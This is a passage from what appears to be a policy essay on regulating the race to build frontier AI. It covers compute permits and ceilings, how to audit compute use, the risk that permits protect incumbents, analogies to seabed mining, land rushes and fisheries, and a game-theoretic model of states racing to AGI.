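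The authority could instead refund unused permits without reducing next year's allocation. It should then cancel those permits, because giving B's 15 unused units to A and C would speed up B's rivals and give B less reason to slow down. The equal-quota rule in the table has this flaw, since D's spare 5 units go to companies that are already larger.

### Better algorithms weaken a fixed ceiling

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies that rate to the 100 units.

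| Years after the ceiling begins | What 100 units can do, in units of the first year | Ceiling that would keep capability constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 283 | 35 |
| 2 | 800 | 12.5 |

A ceiling that stays at 100 therefore slows progress but doesn't stop it. The ceiling also makes a secret algorithm more valuable. If A finds a method that doubles what each unit can do, B can't catch up by buying more chips, so the race would shift from compute to research methods.

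Yudkowsky suggested lowering the ceiling on a fixed schedule, but it is unclear how fast to lower it. An eight-month halving time calls for a 65 percent cut in the first year, while a 14-month one calls for about 45 percent. The authority would have to guess, and companies would have a reason to hide their improvements. The draft treaty also restricts research on algorithms, which would be much harder to police than chips.

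A ceiling might also slow the search for better algorithms, because testing them takes compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that some of the biggest past improvements helped large models far more than small ones. If that remains true, companies limited to smaller models would gain less from new methods than the table implies.

### Counting compute

An authority can estimate the compute behind a model from the hardware:

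operations = chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

If 100,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, a third of Aguirre's ceiling. The authority can check this figure against the model's size and training data, because basic training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters and trains on 50 trillion tokens also needs 3 × 10^26 operations. The authority can also check electricity bills, since a data centre with that many chips draws roughly 150 MW.

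These checks only work for computers the authority knows about, so it would need a register that tracks chips from the factory onwards. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then rerun short stretches of the training to check whether the company's records were true.

A limit on total compute needs little more than this. But it treats all uses alike, so a company could stop serving customers and put its whole allowance into stronger models. The company could also cut safety research, which is why limiting resources can sometimes raise the risk in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

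A limit on the share of compute used for capability research applies more directly to racing in Gan's model, where racing companies put half their compute into such research. It doesn't restrict compute for customers or safety work, but it still rewards scaling. Under a 10 percent limit, a company with 100 units may use 10 for research. If it buys another 50 to serve customers, its research allowance grows to 15. A fixed allowance, such as 5 units for every company, would remove that reward.

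Either kind of research limit requires someone to classify computing work by its purpose. Inspectors can recognise a big training run because thousands of chips work together steadily for weeks, whereas customer traffic rises and falls during the day. Small experiments are harder to spot. The hardest case is a company's own model proposing experiments for its researchers, because the chips do the same kind of work when the model answers a customer. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so companies could argue over how to classify it.

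Auditors would need random samples of the company's computing jobs, access to its code, and staff who could report cheating without being fired. Even then, they would probably catch a large hidden project more easily than a gradual drift from 10 to 13 percent. A company might trust its rivals' figures for total compute but not for research, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models companies race when they can't see what the others are doing.

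### Do permits protect incumbents?

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that the leaders of AI companies would profit from regulation that created a government-backed cartel, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Permits based on past use fit that description well. In the example, company A gets free permits for half of all training compute, while a fifth company would have to buy its first permit from a competitor.

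New York's taxis show how valuable such protection can become. The city limited the number of taxis from 1937, and by 2014 a single permit cost more than $1 million. Permit owners gained from a shortage that left passengers with fewer taxis. The price collapsed after Uber and Lyft found a way around the limit. A company with a better algorithm could get around a compute ceiling in a similar way.

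One reply is that permits need only cover the largest users. If the authority exempted anyone who used less than 1 unit, most start-ups and universities would never need a permit. Any that reach the frontier already have to spend billions on chips, and a ceiling stops the leader from outspending them further. Under equal quotas, D gets everything it asks for while A gets less than half.

This reply is weaker for a newcomer that grows as fast as Anthropic has since 2023. If governments had handed out permits that year based on past use, Anthropic would have needed many of its rivals' permits to grow as much as it has.

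An authority can keep the market open to newcomers by selling permits for one year at a time and reserving some for them. When the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power plants in the 1990s, it gave most permits to existing plants but held back about 2.8 percent for yearly auctions. In the four-company auction with a limit of 40, reserving 10 units for D would take 10 from B and reduce the total value from 810 to 800. That small loss would keep a fourth competitor in the market, if D uses the permits and doesn't pass them to A.

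Incumbents would still lobby for the version that suits them. The European Union gave power companies free carbon permits from 2005, and many raised their prices as if they had paid for them. Most power companies have had to buy their permits since 2013, so governments can correct an overly generous rule, but that correction took eight years. The leading AI companies could change several times in that period, or one of them could use its free permits to keep its lead.

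## Where do the analogies fail?

The earlier reforms depended on conditions that frontier AI may not meet. One authority usually controlled entry, the prize often existed before anyone competed for it, and officials could see what the contestants did. Most of the losses fell on the contestants, and a mistaken allocation did not become obsolete within months. None of the earlier cases met every condition either, so it helps to know which missing conditions mattered.

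### Companies that answer to different states

The FCC could auction radio licences because nobody could legally use those frequencies in the United States without one. No government has that power over every AI company. Deep-seabed mining shows what can happen when an important country stays outside the system.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created a single body, the International Seabed Authority (ISA), to control mining beyond any country's waters. In a policy brief, the ISA (2024) explains how it keeps sites for latecomers. A developed country or its company that wants to explore for nodules, metal-rich rocks on the seabed, must propose an area big enough for two mines. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and hands over its survey data. The ISA then decides which part the applicant gets and reserves the other for developing countries or its own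 mining arm.

An applicant that arrives first gets only half of the seabed area it proposes, and because it doesn't know which half, it has little reason to make one better than the other. The rest is reserved, so a poorer country can still get a surveyed site decades later. Jamaica's contractor signed for one in 2021, some thirty years after the first applicants gave up their reserved areas. But the reservation also made sponsorship by a small country valuable. Seven contractors hold 502,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed, and 30 percent of it is held by two subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company (TMC), sponsored by Nauru and Tonga.

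The United States never joined the convention. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026) explains that a 1980 law lets an American agency, NOAA, license US companies to mine the international seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licensing. TMC's American subsidiary then applied for areas that overlap its sister companies' ISA contracts. Another company and its subsidiary applied for areas that include some of the ISA's reserved sites.

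The U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining* prioritises licence applications in the order they arrive. An application that is mostly complete keeps its place if the company fixes it in time, which gives companies another reason to file early. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reports that in the main Pacific mining zone, American claims and applications cover about half as much seabed as the ISA has designated for mining. Companies filed most of the applications within 18 months, while the ISA has been issuing exploration licences for 25 years. Some of the American applications overlap.

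The US government can avoid a race in its own waters because it controls the seabed there. In November 2026 it auctioned exploration leases off American Samoa, days after a court ruled against the process (Euronews, *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling*, 2026). One company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). The government doesn't claim to own the seabed on the high seas, so it has nothing to auction there.

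It is too early to say that the American route has defeated the international one. NOAA had issued no mining permits by mid-November, though TMC expected a decision on its application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA warned in 2017 that a company's rights under American law "are not secured internationally". The ISA has opened an inquiry into whether TMC is keeping to its contracts, and Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that TMC's two subsidiaries took the ISA to an international tribunal over the inquiry.

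The gap in the ISA's control also predates Trump's order. ASIL Insights (2025) describes the 1980 law as part of a "reciprocating states" regime, in which countries with similar mining laws would recognise each other's licences. The ISA still hasn't finished its rules for commercial mining, so a company that wants to start soon has a reason to seek a licence elsewhere. An international AI authority that took decades to write its rules would probably lose members too.

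AI companies are easier to bring under one rule than this comparison suggests. The three that have held the capability record since 2024, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are all American, so one government could bind them all. Other countries could bar any company that broke a common release date from selling there. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, an American slowdown would do less harm than its opponents fear, though China could change course.

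### When would a state speed up?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries choosing how fast to develop AGI. It assumes that one will develop AGI first and receive a benefit A, while the other receives a smaller benefit B. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c for the shared danger.

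Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is smaller than c, both countries can remain cautious, but they can also get stuck accelerating.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.2 × 60, or 12. The table shows what one country can expect after subtracting the danger.

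| Choices | Danger costs 8 | Danger costs 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both stay cautious | 70 | 70 |
| This country accelerates alone | 74 | 62 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 50 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 62 | 50 |

When the danger reduces a country's payoff by 8, accelerating is better whether its rival is cautious (74 instead of 70) or accelerates too (62 instead of 50). Both countries therefore accelerate and end up with 62, although each would have had 70 if both had stayed cautious. When the danger reduces the payoff by 20, a country gains nothing by abandoning caution first. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it will too, because it would get 50 instead of the 38 it would get by staying cautious.

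Sharing the benefits could change that choice. If a treaty gave the winner 85 and the loser 55, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 12 to 6. Both governments could then stay cautious even if the loss from the danger were only 8. Better evidence that the danger is high would have a similar effect, if both governments believed it. They would still need a way to check on each other, because each accelerates if it thinks the other will.

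That last result depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates the whole danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the danger may be greater when both accelerate. If the danger reduced a country's payoff by 20 when one country was reckless and by 40 when both were, a country facing a reckless rival would get 38 by staying cautious and only 30 by joining in. It would slow down alone, as a leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case.

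In a repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and a country can punish a rival that accelerates by accelerating for good from the next round. Suppose the danger again lowers a country's payoff by 8 and the two paces yield the same payoff until AGI arrives. A country that breaks the agreement gets its extra 12 only if AGI arrives before the rival responds, but it bears the added danger no matter when AGI arrives. It therefore gains from cheating only if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival responds is above two-thirds. That chance rises the longer the cheating goes unnoticed.

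The model treats the two countries as identical and assumes that governments decide how fast their companies go, although the US government mostly leaves that choice to the companies. The model also leaves out the possibility that a follower gains more than the leader by copying its work. If copying is as easy as Arbel and Tokson argue, A and B may be close together, and governments have less to gain from racing than they think.

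### A prize that does not exist yet

Slowing the contest to build an AI model that can design new medicines delays whatever good the model would do, because the model will not exist until someone builds it. The Oklahoma land rush was different, since the land would have been there whether settlers arrived in 1889 or 1899.

Suppose such a model would save a million lives a year. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, delaying the model by a year saves more lives on average than it loses if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.0125 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the delay has to cut the chance by more than ten percentage points. Two people who agree on how much a delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe can therefore disagree about whether it is worthwhile, because they expect different death tolls.

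Gold miners in the nineteenth-century American West also competed for something that nobody had found yet. Under the mining camp rules Libecap describes, whoever discovered a new district usually received two claims, and everyone else could have one. This gave people a reason to search but kept the discoverer from taking the whole district. Miners also had to work their claims, which in one district meant at least one day in three during the season. An AI rule could similarly leave a small bonus for a new capability while removing most of the prize for beating a rival.

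Companies would still have a reason to build better models if the whole prize were removed, because they could sell them. Removing the prize might also help today's customers. In Gan's main scenario, racing companies have 45 percent of their compute left for customers after research and safety. If halving the prize share cut research to 8 percent, customers would get 87 percent. That would make current models cheaper or faster, but it would not help a patient who needs a drug that only a later model could find.

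A patent race at least brings forward the date when the patent expires and anyone can use the invention. AI models have no such date, though the public gets some of the same benefit when open-weight developers catch up.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate. Under a 1987 arms treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles, and each could send inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles. But an inspector who watches a company delete a model can't be sure that no copy remains.

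Libecap explains that resources people can't observe cost more to measure and protect, which is why some rules cover only the fish that boats land or the oil that companies pump. A rule on AI releases also doesn't cover the models a company keeps for its own research. Gold miners had similar trouble because they could stake a claim on the surface, but the owner of a vein could follow it wherever it ran underground, and when veins merged, courts had to decide who owned the gold.

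Public records could mislead officials too. In 1883 the California Redwood Company used agents who hired 400 people to claim forest plots as individual settlers, and it acquired 57,000 acres that way. Officials could see every claim but not who was behind it. The deception added an estimated $670 to $870 to the cost of each 160-acre plot, which the timber companies bought for about $1,120. They cheated anyway because the law gave them no honest way to get enough forest. An AI rule that left developers no workable way to comply would encourage similar deception.

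Weak detection also means that penalties must be larger, which hurts honest companies that are wrongly accused. Suppose a company gains 100 by hiding a model, inspectors catch 20 percent of cheats, and they wrongly accuse 5 percent of honest companies. Cheating raises the chance of a penalty by 15 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least 667 to deter it, and an honest company would lose 33 on average. If inspectors caught 80 percent of cheats with the same rate of false accusations, a penalty of 134 would be enough, and an honest company would lose about 7. Fishery managers can rely on modest fines if they weigh most of the catch, but AI inspectors might need fines large enough to ruin a company.

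In RAND's repeated model, however, inspectors only need to find cheating before it decides the race. That may be possible when progress takes years, but much harder if a few months of secret work would be enough to win.

### Danger to people outside the race

If ten farmers spend too much on horses to race for a plot, they bear most of the loss themselves. An AI catastrophe would also harm people who never competed. Removing the prize for speed doesn't solve this problem, because each company still bears only part of the risk it creates and so goes faster than is good for everyone.

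This kind of harm can continue after a race has ended, as it did in the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, when drought and wind stripped soil from farms on the Great Plains. Settlers had claimed the land long before, but many had farms so small that they had to plant nearly all their land to earn a living, which left the soil exposed. A farmer could slow the wind by leaving strips unplanted, but that meant giving up a third to half of the farm's crop land, and much of the benefit went to neighbours downwind.

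Libecap reports that controlling the Dust Bowl erosion would have required farmers to protect all the cultivated land across at least 50,000 acres. A 160-acre farm was 0.3 percent of that area, so its owner had little reason to act alone. Between 1930 and 1964 the average farm grew by 74 percent, and the share of crop land left unplanted almost quadrupled. Droughts in the 1950s and 1970s caused less severe erosion. Larger farms could afford to leave land idle, and their owners kept more of the benefit. Compute quotas that are too small could similarly weaken the incentive to do safety work.

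Courts could make AI companies pay for the danger they create, but only up to what the companies own. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion, which is 1 percent of its own value. It would ignore the other 99 percent of the expected damage. Requiring insurance would help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could cover a loss that size. A limit on the danger itself, such as a safety standard that a model must meet before use, doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay afterwards.

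Unlike the settlers, AI companies share a danger that gives them one reason to accept a common limit. A settler who won a good plot could enjoy it no matter how much his rivals had wasted, but an AI catastrophe could destroy even what the winning company gained.

### Mistakes that last for decades

The Homestead Act's 160-acre farms worked in the wet Midwest but were too small for the dry plains further west. Libecap estimates that a drought in eastern Montana between 1917 and 1921 turned a typical homestead's yearly income of $2,225 into a loss of $114. In three Montana counties, the number of farms fell by 43 percent from 1916 to 1930, and the average farm doubled in size. It took more than 60 years for farms across the Great Plains to reach a more suitable size.

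The government had received good advice as early as 1878, when the explorer and scientist John Wesley Powell proposed 2,560-acre plots for grazing land. Congress rejected the idea, and even in 1916 it allowed ranchers only 640 acres, when a viable ranch commonly needed 10,000. Many people believed that small farms would soon succeed there and that ranchers were in the way.

Even a plainly bad allocation is hard to change once people have come to depend on it. Farmers had bought equipment and borrowed money for their plots, and towns had grown up to serve them. Nobody could be sure who would gain from a new division. Libecap finds that governments therefore usually act only after much of the value is gone, and then only partly.

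A slow correction would do much more harm in AI. If the compute needed for a given level of AI performance keeps halving every eight months, it would fall about 4,000-fold in the eight years that the European Union took to correct its free carbon permits. By then, a compute quota that made sense at the start would bear almost no relation to the original danger.

Governments can avoid some of this by not granting permanent rights. A one-year compute permit expires before its holder can make long-term plans around it, and a common release date gives no company a right it could sell. Recent American AI rules have been easy to change, perhaps too easy. The country quotas for chips lasted only four months, so no country had come to rely on them. But companies can't plan around a rule they expect to disappear, so short permits work best under a law that sets out in advance how officials will revise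 them.

Libecap draws a different lesson from this history. He thinks governments did best when they accepted the claims people had already worked out among themselves, and worst when they imposed small, equal plots. He criticises modern limits on fishing quotas for the same reason. His advice suits land, where the aim is to produce as much as possible, but it suits AI less well when a limit exists to stop the leader from scaling quickly, because slowing down then means losing some output. Local agreements among miners worked because the miners mainly affected each other, whereas the leading AI companies would be deciding how much risk everyone else must bear.

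### Which cases come closest?

The table compares the main cases. The entries are judgments, and several depend on which country or rule one has in mind.

| Case | One authority controls entry | Prize exists beforehand | Easy to observe | Losses stay with contestants | Mistakes correctable in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patents | Within each country | No | Filings, yes | Mostly | Partly, as patents expire |
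| Western land | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Radio licences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, through resale |
| Grid queues | Within each region | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Stock exchanges | Only on each exchange | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Generic drugs | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Fisheries | In national waters | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Seabed mining | No | Yes | Mostly | Probably not | Too early to know |
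| AI deployment | Within each country | No | Releases only | No | Yes, for release dates |
| AI compute | Partly, through chips and grids | Partly | Large sites only | No | Only if permits expire |

Deployment is closest to the generic drug case. In both cases, a company has to prepare a product before it can compete, and the winner gets a period of sales without equal rivals. One agency can also decide when sales begin, at least within its own country. But drug companies often know the first filing date years ahead, and they copy a medicine that doctors already use. Nobody knows when the next AI capability will arrive, and the danger may begin before a company applies to sell it.

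Allocating compute is most like allocating grid connections, and data centres are already waiting in grid queues. The capacity is physical and countable, it grows over time, and developers claim more than they will use. A grid operator can decide who connects first without understanding what happens inside the building. But the operator wants to connect every useful project as soon as it can, so its rules remove speculators and don't slow down a company that is ready to build. A ceiling on total compute would be more like a catch quota for a fish stock that moves between countries.
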